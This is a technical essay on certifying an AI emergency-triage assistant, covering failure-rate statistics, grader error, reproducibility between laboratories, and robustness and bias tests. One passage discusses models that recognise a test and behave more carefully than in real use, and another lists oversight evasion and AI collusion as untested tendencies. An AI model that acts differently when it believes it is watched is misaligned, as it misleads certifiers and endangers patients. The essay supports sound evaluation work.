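All of these plans limit the average failure rate. Suppose older patients with vague symptoms make up 5% of urgent patients, and the assistant under-triages 15% of them and 0.2% of the other urgent patients. Its average failure rate is 0.94%, which meets a 1% limit despite the 15% rate among the older patients with vague symptoms.

If a group makes up about 5% of urgent patients, a random sample of 299 urgent patients would include only about 15 from that group. After zero failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 15 cases, that limit is 18%. To bring the limit for this group down to 1%, the laboratory would need to test 299 patients from the group alone and find no failures.

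Testing many groups separately makes it harder for a manufacturer's product to pass. If a scheme required no failures on 299 cases in each of ten groups, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% in every group would pass all ten tests just 5% of the time. To avoid this, the scheme would have to allow some failures in larger samples, or accept a looser limit for each group than for the average.

The scheme must also name the groups in advance, using features a hospital can identify, such as age, sex, language or main complaint. If the laboratory searches through hundreds of combinations afterwards, some will show high failure rates by chance. The laboratory should retest any group found this way on new patients. A test plan cannot guarantee a failure rate for groups nobody has thought of.

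### Targets that testing cannot reach

A 1% limit is lenient compared with the targets for other safety-critical systems. In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand copies of the system, running day and night, would take 34 years to complete that testing.

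Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They showed that an observer who starts with no prior knowledge and sees a system run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. They also defended the target itself, because with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

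The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, SIL 4, a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Demonstrating this would take 29,956 failure-free tests. For a function that operates continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take about 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

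Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. The triage assistant fits this description, because it may get a new note only every few minutes, while a laboratory could run 30,000 notes through many copies in a day. The slow part is deciding whether each answer is right. If three doctors each spend five minutes on every note, 29,956 notes take them about 7,500 hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers have shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the "oracle", the person or program that judges the answers. If the doctors misjudge one note in 1,000, the laboratory can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

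### Evidence from before the test

One reply to these limits is that nobody judges a product by its test results alone. A manufacturer may have proved part of the software correct, or have built similar products that worked well. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if a proof covers all but a share *w* of the inputs, the tester can sample only the unproved inputs and needs about *w* times as many cases as without the proof.

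If vital-sign rules again settle 60% of urgent patients correctly, the other 40% can have a failure rate of up to 2.5% without pushing the overall rate above 1%, so 119 failure-free cases from that group are enough. A random sample of 299 urgent patients would contain about 120 patients from that group, so the laboratory can skip the easy cases but still needs about the same number of hard ones.

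Conservative Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results in a more general way. An assessor using ordinary Bayesian methods must state a complete distribution of beliefs about the failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, for example 75% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. Out of all the distributions that fit this statement, they use the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, then after *n* failure-free cases the confidence that the rate is within the limit *p* is at least

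θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the triage assistant, with ε = 0.1% and *p* = 1%, reaching 95% takes this many cases:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong prior confidence greatly reduces the testing required, so manufacturers have an incentive to claim it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence a good record supports. Starting from ignorance, after *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successful products would therefore justify about 92% confidence in the next, if the products were similar and somebody had measured their success. Few makers of language model products have such a record. In slides titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) also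 notes that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

The method can also produce results that look paradoxical. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor suspects that test results are positively correlated, each success at first raises the assessor's confidence, but after enough of them, further successes lower it. A very long run of successes may mean that the test cases are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. The decline doesn't occur if the system may be completely free of faults. This is possible for a simple shutdown system, but no one can plausibly claim it for a language model.

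### Staged release

The other common reply is to release the product gradually and learn from its use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, which itself makes deployment hard to justify. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues' argument that some "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. They propose limiting early use and expanding it as failure-free operation accumulates.

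For the triage assistant, a test on 299 cases without a failure could justify use in a few departments, with follow-up of every urgent patient. After 2,995 urgent patients without a failure, the manufacturer could claim a failure rate below 0.1%. If the true rate were 1%, though, the assistant would under-triage about 30 of 2,995 urgent patients. Whether that risk is acceptable is partly a political question, as Littlewood and Strigini say of lower initial targets in general. The risk would be easier to justify if nurses chose a category before seeing the assistant's.

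The hospital also has to record failures in enough detail to separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A triage log that only counts "wrong categories" would have this defect.

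The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

### Statistical guidance and current practice

The most useful recent guidance is AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST announced in *New Report* in February 2026. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. A certificate for the triage assistant needs generalized accuracy, because the hospital will treat new patients. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, so two models that differ clearly on the fixed set may not differ clearly across the larger population.

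NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and how consistently a language model answers it. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models. They can give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. They would add little to a test with no failures, because there would be no variation to analyse.

Other guidance is broader or less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces another draft, open for comment until October, on designing assessments for particular organisations. NAAIMES's *Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network for AI measurement, covers how to design, code and run automated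 evaluations. For medical products, Lenz reports that the FDA is still asking for advice on sample sizes and endpoints.

Published evaluations often lack even basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 7% relied entirely on random sampling to choose their questions. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures for leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The companies already have these figures, so they could report an upper limit without further testing. For example, zero harmful answers to 520 independent prompts would support a limit of 0.57%.

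## Test sets and graders whose results can be reproduced

A certifier can rely on a measured failure rate only if a second laboratory would get about the same figure. In-house evaluations seldom have to meet that standard. A developer can pick notes that look interesting, judge the answers at a glance and stop once the assistant seems good enough, which may be a sensible way to build a product.

Besides a measurand, a certification test needs a validated method, one shown to detect what it should. For example, a laboratory could deliberately spoil 5% of the assistant's answers and check that the method reports the extra failures. The laboratory must then state an uncertainty that accounts for doubtful reference answers, grading mistakes and sample size. Finally, several laboratories must run the method on the same configuration and get results that agree within that uncertainty.

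### What the test set represents

NAAIMES, the international network for AI measurement, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, list what they leave out and explain why the tasks are relevant to real use. Exam questions about heart attacks would measure medical knowledge, but a model that answers them all correctly may still propose category 4 when a nurse's note mentions only nausea and an aching jaw.

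A large test set can miss its subject too. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to match them to the 22 capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Five categories had no questions at all:

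- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

The Code applies to the makers of foundation models, so these gaps matter little for a triage assistant. The finding of "no questions" also covers only the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined. They left out others, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic were using.

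The study's explanation of the large numbers is more relevant to certification. More than 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Most of the 9,502 questions counted under processing images and sound contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words. A triage test set could mislead in the same way if nearly all of its 20,000 notes labelled "cardiac" described crushing chest pain.

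### Why a model's failure rate doesn't transfer to the product

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue against reusing a failure rate that a supplier measured on the foundation model. A manufacturer's product may inherit the model's tendency to make a certain error, but not the measured rate, because the product's prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and users all affect how often the error occurs. In the triage assistant, the blood pressure rule would lower the rate of missed emergencies, while a badly chosen passage from the protocol could raise it. If the supplier reports that the model misses 3% of heart attacks in written cases, the manufacturer learns little more than that missed heart attacks belong on its hazard list.

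Palia and colleagues allow some transfer between the two configurations, but only if somebody shows which parts match, explains how the other parts could affect the error, and retests those other parts.

They also want testers to check an answer's effects as well as its wording. An agent's statement that it has issued a refund doesn't prove the money moved, and a fluent clinical note may be missing the word "not" in the saved record. A laboratory testing the triage assistant should therefore read the category from both the nurse's screen and the log, since the code between the model and the screen could change it.

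Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, base their argument on experience and twelve illustrative products rather than an experiment. They propose a 13-part record that ends with the narrowest claim the evidence supports, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the record improves decisions. Their main point is still hard to dispute for certification, because it requires only that the laboratory test what the manufacturer sells.

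Good records would also help reviewers question a score. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer at the bank BNP Paribas who asked what a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI was based on. Somebody had to search a 209-line log to find the ten responses. If each response was simply marked right or wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 0.19 to 0.81.

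Quériaux and colleagues built a dashboard that links every score to its test run and the model's answers. It uses public benchmarks to score models on 12 of the 18 technical requirements that an independent research project derived from the AI Act. The other six have no public benchmark. Because the dashboard tests models, its scores have the transfer problem that Palia and colleagues describe.

### Reference answers when experts disagree

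The laboratory needs a correct category for every note, but competent doctors disagree about triage. Suppose three doctors independently categorise 1,000 notes. All three consider the patient urgent in 900 of them. In the other 100, two consider the patient urgent and the third would have let the patient wait. The assistant under-triages 4 of the 900 and 16 of the 100.

By majority vote, the assistant's under-triage rate is 2%, which just meets a 2% limit. If the laboratory discards the disputed notes as unreliable, the rate drops to 0.4%, but this removes the patients whom the assistant is most likely to miss.

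The doctors could instead discuss the disputed notes until they agree, as Prandi and colleagues' experts did with their labels. Only a fifth of the items in that study went to more than one expert, so most of the reference labels apparently reflect one person's judgement. In a discussion, everyone may also adopt the senior doctor's view, so the laboratory should keep the independent votes as well.

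A later diagnosis can settle some disputes, but often only for patients who stayed in hospital or came back. Grading by later diagnosis also counts emergencies that nobody could have recognised from the note. The certification scheme should set a rule for all these cases before testing. The doctors should work without seeing the assistant's proposals, since a plausible proposal could influence their choice.

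### Leaks and secret test sets

A test set loses much of its value if the model was trained on it, because the model may then reproduce a memorised answer. GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited by Prandi and colleagues.

Hospital notes are private, so a foundation model is unlikely to have trained on them before the first test. But the test can leak them. If the laboratory sends 3,000 notes to the supplier's servers, the supplier could keep them for training unless a contract forbids it. The manufacturer's logs may hold another copy, and its developers could use that to learn which patients' notes will be used to test the next version.

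NAAIMES calls tuning on the final test data a common and serious mistake. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With that split, a final test with 299 urgent patients would require about 1,000 to 1,500 urgent patients in total, though NAAIMES says absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages. For a certificate, the laboratory should hold the final test set while the manufacturer tunes the assistant on other patients.

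The laboratory can look for leaks by collecting new notes from the same hospitals. If the assistant under-triages 0.5% of the old patients and 3% of the new ones, it has probably benefited from a leak or from tuning, unless the new patients are harder to triage. To check whether they are, the laboratory could run several unrelated products on both sets and use the models that NIST recommends to estimate the difficulty of each note. It could then replace part of the test set every year with notes of similar difficulty.

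A trusted body could hold such a set for all laboratories, much as measurement institutes supply blood samples with a known cholesterol content. NIST has started a similar programme called AITE, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them on hidden data in a closed environment. According to NIST's evaluation plan, AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and will add very few tests or results in its first phase. The three tests concern image analysis, so AITE does not yet hold a set of emergency notes.

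If the test notes are secret, a manufacturer can't challenge a wrong reference answer, but an independent panel could review disputed notes on the manufacturer's behalf. The laboratory can also publish its methods without publishing the notes. Canada's AI safety institute recommends a similar balance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

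### Human and automated graders

The assistant's free-text reasons need a grader, a person or program that judges whether they contain a false clinical fact.

Most product teams still rely on people to evaluate their products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with 19 practitioners who work on language model products. Twelve described starting with informal "vibe checks", 15 worked with experts in the field, and 17 collected feedback from users. Three used a language model as a grader. None ran a full benchmark suite on their product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless".

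Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One was on a team that measured "groundedness", meaning how well the product's answers stick to the retrieved documents, but had no acceptance criterion for it. When this person asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered.

A certifier can't rely on vibe checks, because a second laboratory can't repeat a gut feeling. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable products. That is reasonable for development, and one participant turned his reactions into written criteria. The interviews are a small sample from early 2025, and automated grading may have become more common since.

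Human graders need calibration, which the laboratory can provide by giving them a rubric with explicit criteria for each score and having them practise on answers with agreed scores. Graders may still read the criteria differently, or shift their standards as they see more answers. To detect these problems, the laboratory can mix in earlier answers with known scores and have two people grade part of the set independently. It should also hide from the graders which version of the product produced each answer.

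An automated grader receives the note, the answer and the rubric, and returns a verdict. Language models used as graders tend to give higher scores to long answers and to text generated by the same model. When comparing two answers, they also tend to pick the one in a particular position. A grader built on the same foundation model as the assistant may also miss heart attacks that the assistant missed.

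NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. A laboratory might then count how many explanations are correctly formatted instead of how many are correct.

Evaluators often report agreement between graders as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

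A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the doctors mark 2% of answers wrong, a grader that approves every answer agrees with them 98% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Prandi and colleagues compared three models' labels with experts' labels on 597 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement. But it missed 24% of the capability labels the experts assigned, and 22% of the capability labels it assigned were wrong. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory looking for failures in 1% or 2% of answers would need a much more accurate grader.

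Kappa also depends on how common failures are. A grader that catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 2% of correct ones has a kappa of 0.89 if 20% of all answers are wrong, but only 0.61 if 2% are. A certification scheme should therefore ask for the grader's detection rate and false alarm rate, which the laboratory can use to correct its result.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The answers that a grader flags include the real failures it detects and the correct answers it flags by mistake. If *r* is the true failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the observed rate is *rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*. Solving for *r* gives

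true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader flags 3% of all answers, detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Among 3,000 answers, the grader would flag 90, of which about 31 would be real failures and 59 false alarms, and it would miss about three failures.

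The laboratory has only estimates of the grader's two error rates, which makes the result less certain. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a test on 3,000 independent answers. In the last two rows, the laboratory estimated the detection rate from 100 known failures.

| How the laboratory knows the false alarm rate | Interval for the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| Both of the grader's error rates treated as exact | 0.4% to 1.8% |
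| From 500 correct answers | 0% to 2.7% |
| From 5,000 correct answers | 0.3% to 2.0% |

With a 2% limit, the assistant would pass comfortably if the laboratory ignored the uncertainty about the grader, but it would fail if the laboratory included that uncertainty and had checked the grader on only 500 correct answers. Most of the interval's extra width comes from the false alarm rate, because false alarms outnumber real failures.

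It would be cheaper for doctors to reread the 90 flagged answers and throw out the false alarms. The laboratory would then have to estimate only the missed failures, but it would still need the grader's detection rate to do so. It should measure that rate on the assistant's real errors, as with runtime checks. If the grader catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the real ones, a flag rate of 3% corresponds to a true failure rate of 2.1%.

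NAAIMES mentions another option, prediction-powered inference, in which doctors also grade a random sample of the test answers. Suppose the grader flags 3% of all answers and 15 out of a sample of 500, while the doctors find 6 failures in the sample. The grader's rate in the sample is 1.8 percentage points too high, so the corrected overall rate is 1.2%. This method doesn't rely on a detection rate from another set of answers, but rare failures again require a large sample.

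### Comparisons between laboratories

Two laboratories can follow the same written method and still get different results. The best-documented example for language models is in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their results at first differed by more than five percentage points.

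The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens they allowed for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4 ± 0.5% for the American institute and 94.8 ± 0.6% for the British one.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute measured 73.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the American institute measured 82.7. In a product test, the manufacturer's prompt is part of the configuration, so the laboratory must not change it. This removes one source of disagreement, but differences in scoring remain. Hosting also matters because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as NAAIMES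 notes.

Laboratories in other fields detect such problems through proficiency tests. A provider sends every laboratory the same sample, and each reports its result without knowing the others'. VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World*, from the Dutch measurement institute, mentions the Eₙ score as a common way to judge the results:

Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(U² + V²)

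*U* and *V* are the 95% uncertainties of the two values, and a score beyond ±1 usually indicates a problem. The margins in the GSM8K results match the standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 questions, so the 95% uncertainties are about twice those margins. With the American result as the reference, the British result has a score of about −1.02, just outside the limit. If both institutes used the same questions, the choice of questions can't explain the difference, so some difference in method probably remained.

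The institutes met every week during the pilot and debugged their code together, so it was not a proficiency test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a later exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise dealt with AI agents. All three were meant to refine testing practice, as UK AISI explains, rather than to grade the institutes.

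Nobody appears to offer a proficiency test for language model products yet. This is a problem for laboratories, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) notes that the standard gives no guidance on what the other comparisons might be, so an exercise like the institutes' might count. ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO, 2023) already covers providers of proficiency tests in all fields.

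A provider could ask each laboratory to grade the same 1,000 stored answers from a triage assistant, and then to run the assistant itself and grade the results. If the laboratories agreed on the stored answers but not on their own runs, the problem would lie in how they operated the assistant. Singapore would be a natural place to try this because it announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The scheme recognises firms for their technical competence and readiness to test AI systems within a defined scope, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

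### Standards for the test method

The international series ISO/IEC 42119 covers the testing of AI. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, says Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation frameworks for verification and validation. Part 8 is closer to what a laboratory testing the triage assistant needs, because ISO defines its scope as generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text. It will cover quality assessment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and the analysis and documentation of results.

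Singapore put Part 8 forward for discussion in April 2026, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). By mid-2026 it was an approved project but still had only a working-group draft, so laboratories can't yet rely on it. Even the finished standard is unlikely to include reference notes for emergency triage, because it is meant to cover all text systems.

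NIST published draft benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was still a draft in July, when NAAIMES based its own guidance on it. The NAAIMES guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. A laboratory assessing the triage assistant would have to do both. UK AISI reports that NAAIMES will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

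### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested. NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance warns that test results may therefore not hold in real use, and advises evaluators to report any answer in which a model mentions being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring how often this happens is still an open research problem.

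If the assistant is more careful during the test than in the hospital, the laboratory will underestimate its failure rate. Adding more cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The laboratory should therefore use real notes, send them through the ordinary interface and remove labels such as "test case 17". It could also run a separate set of notes with and without an added sentence announcing a test. A clear difference would show that the assistant responds to such cues, and the certifier should then give more weight to failures recorded in hospitals. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since the model might have treated both versions as a test.

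## Tests with rephrased inputs, changed personal attributes and attacks

A laboratory can also test the triage assistant by changing a note and comparing its answers to the original and changed versions. The tester states beforehand what should happen to the triage category, then counts the cases where something else happens. Changing the wording tests robustness, changing the patient's sex or ethnicity tests for bias, and adding text meant to manipulate the model tests security.

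Such tests need fewer expert judgements than measuring a failure rate does. If the assistant proposes category 2 for "nausea and an aching jaw" and category 4 for "feels sick, jaw aches", at least one proposal is wrong, and the laboratory can tell this without asking three doctors. But an assistant that put every patient in category 4 would be consistent, so the laboratory also has to measure the failure rate.

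### Which changes should alter the category

Doctors have to decide before the test which changes matter. For a note that belongs in category 4, the rules might include these:

| Change to the note | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "58-year-old woman" becomes "58F" | Same category |
| "Nausea" becomes "naseua" | Same category |
| The nurse adds where the patient parked | Same category |
| "No chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | Never a less urgent category |
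| Systolic blood pressure falls from 118 to 78 | Category 1 or 2 |

Some rewordings that look harmless change the meaning of the input. "Fainted, then hit her head" and "hit her head, then fainted" contain the same words, but the second suggests a brain injury. A program that automatically reordered the words would therefore count a correct change of category as a violation.

The laboratory also needs to know how often the answer changes when the input stays the same. If the assistant proposes category 3 in 90% of runs on a note and category 2 in the rest, two runs of the unchanged note will disagree 18% of the time. A tester who compared one run of the original with one run of a rewording would therefore count 18% of comparisons as violations even if the rewording had no effect.

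*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency across both repeats and close variants. It used 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original and three variants, for example with other names or a different order of clauses. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

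Part of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row, which a model with an independent 98% chance on every try would manage only 72% of the time. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing three wordings is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass a fourth. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant, which is another reason to doubt that a second language model would be a good check on the first. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on a variant that human reviewers had found unambiguous.

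These figures don't predict how a triage assistant would perform, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure for text-only families.

In an emergency department, the product runs once on each patient's note as written, so the failure rate in single runs on real notes should remain the main acceptance criterion. Tests with reworded notes help to show whether that rate would hold in a hospital where nurses write differently. These tests must also use the same settings as the product on sale. The strict score of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort setting, which a manufacturer might also do to save money.

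### Why nobody can check every wording

Suppose a nurse writing a note about one patient could choose among five equivalent expressions at each of 20 positions. That makes 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, different texts. Checking them all at a thousand texts per second would take about 3,000 years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker that can only send texts to a model and read the answers must, in the worst case, try every possible text. Checking becomes practical only when the inputs have a structure that lets a program handle many of them at once.

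Formal verification would avoid this by reasoning about the calculations inside the model. A common method replaces each number with a range that covers every permitted input, then carries the ranges through the network. For a large model, they usually become so wide that they allow every possible answer, and the verifier can't prove anything. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Lumos* that these methods don't scale to modern language models and need access to parameters, which suppliers of proprietary models keep secret. Somebody would also have to define the property to prove, as with proofs about the software around the model.

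Developers could instead train a model so that small changes in its input can cause only small changes in its output. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this reduces accuracy and gives guarantees too weak to justify the loss. It is also a questionable aim for triage, where deleting the "no" from "no chest pain" is a small change to the input that should greatly change the output.

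Narrower guarantees are more realistic. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, certifies robustness to small changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping synonyms. It uses smoothing, in which software randomly alters an input many times and combines the model's answers. If the answers agree strongly enough, a limited number of changes cannot overturn the result. A certificate for synonyms wouldn't cover a note with a missing sentence, and for the certificate to apply, the manufacturer would have to sell the version that runs the model many times per patient.

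Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate limits on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The total cannot exceed the true probability, however much of the tree is unexplored. An assessor could use such a result to reject a product but not to approve it, because the unexplored branches may contain more harmful answers.

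For the triage assistant, this tree has only five branches if the software restricts the answer to one of five categories and the model answers without reasoning first. If the supplier discloses token probabilities, the laboratory could read the probability of each category. It would then know the exact probability of a wrong category for the one note tested. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the tree becomes unmanageable again.

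### Statistical certificates

Some wording will probably always make a language model fail, so a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign certifies how often the model succeeds. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) describes their method, LLMCert-C, originally named QuaCer-C. A program picks a random chain from a database of linked medical facts and writes a multiple-choice question whose answer follows from that chain. The program also varies the names of diseases and drugs, shuffles the supporting text and adds distracting passages. After 250 random questions, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer.

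GPT-4o's average interval was 97% to 100% when the text was in order and had no distracting passages, but 85% to 95% when the text was shuffled and distracting passages were added. The model is old, and newer ones may do better. The test still suits triage, because a nurse who pastes in half a letter from the family doctor adds the same kind of irrelevant text.

Such a certificate gives 95% confidence that the model's success rate on random questions from that program lies within the interval. It does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct, and a model with a high average can still be wrong every time about some group of drugs. The sample size also limits the guarantee, since even 250 correct answers out of 250 give a lower bound of only 98.5%.

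The guarantee also lapses when the configuration or the inputs change, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states for automated graders. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models answered a question only if their confidence reached a set threshold, and otherwise referred it to someone else. The researchers chose a threshold for each model, aiming for at most 20% errors on a set of science questions. When they applied the same thresholds to questions about common misconceptions, the models exceeded the 20% limit by between 1 and 31 percentage points. A triage assistant with an "unable to propose" option would need a similar threshold, and a threshold chosen in a city hospital might not work in a rural one.

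Lumos, a successor to LLMCert-C, is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. Its designers used it to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes. They found that the model gave safe answers at most 10% of the time when a car had to turn right in the rain.

A certification scheme could use a program of this kind to reword real notes. The scheme would publish a list of permitted rewordings, and each laboratory would apply randomly chosen ones to notes it keeps secret. If 299 patients' notes, each reworded once, produced no violation, the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence that such rewordings cause a violation for at most 1% of patients like these. The claim would not cover rewordings that are not on the list.

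### Paired tests for personal attributes

A paired test for bias changes only the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or dialect. Suppose a laboratory makes a male and a female version of each of 2,000 notes for which sex shouldn't matter. The assistant rates the woman as less urgent in 30 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in only about one in 450 tests, whereas a split of 20 and 20 would suggest random variation. The laboratory should therefore report the direction of the differences as well as their number.

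*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports paired tests in which graders compared answers to questions that differed in the patient's identity. The graders found a pooled bias rate of 26% (95% confidence interval: 20% to 31%). The rate did not differ significantly between identity traits or areas of care. The questions came from an adversarial dataset, designed to bring out bias, so ordinary questions would probably produce a lower rate.

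Other researchers have measured far less bias using a different definition. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, asked nine models, including GPT-4, to complete sentences about men and women in various professions. With nothing added to the prompts, all nine gave unbiased answers more than 99% of the time. The automated grader checked whether the text showed more regard for one sex than the other, and it matched human judgement in only 76% of cases. A hospital could not learn from either figure how often a triage assistant would treat men and women differently. Each formal certificate also uses only 50 samples, so even if all 50 answers are unbiased, the estimated probability of an unbiased answer ranges from 93% to 100%.

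Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues exclude prompts in which the attribute is relevant to the answer. Tests for an emergency department can't exclude such cases. Lower abdominal pain may be more urgent in a 30-year-old woman than in a man of the same age, because she could have an ectopic pregnancy. A fall is more dangerous at 85 than at 25. For these pairs of prompts, doctors need to set the correct category for each version or say in which direction it may change.

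The woman with the aching jaw is a harder case. At 58, heart attacks are more common in men than in women, so a model may learn to rate the same symptoms as less urgent in a woman. The lower rating would be consistent with the statistics, but it would still leave her untreated. For this pair, the test should require that both versions get category 1 or 2.

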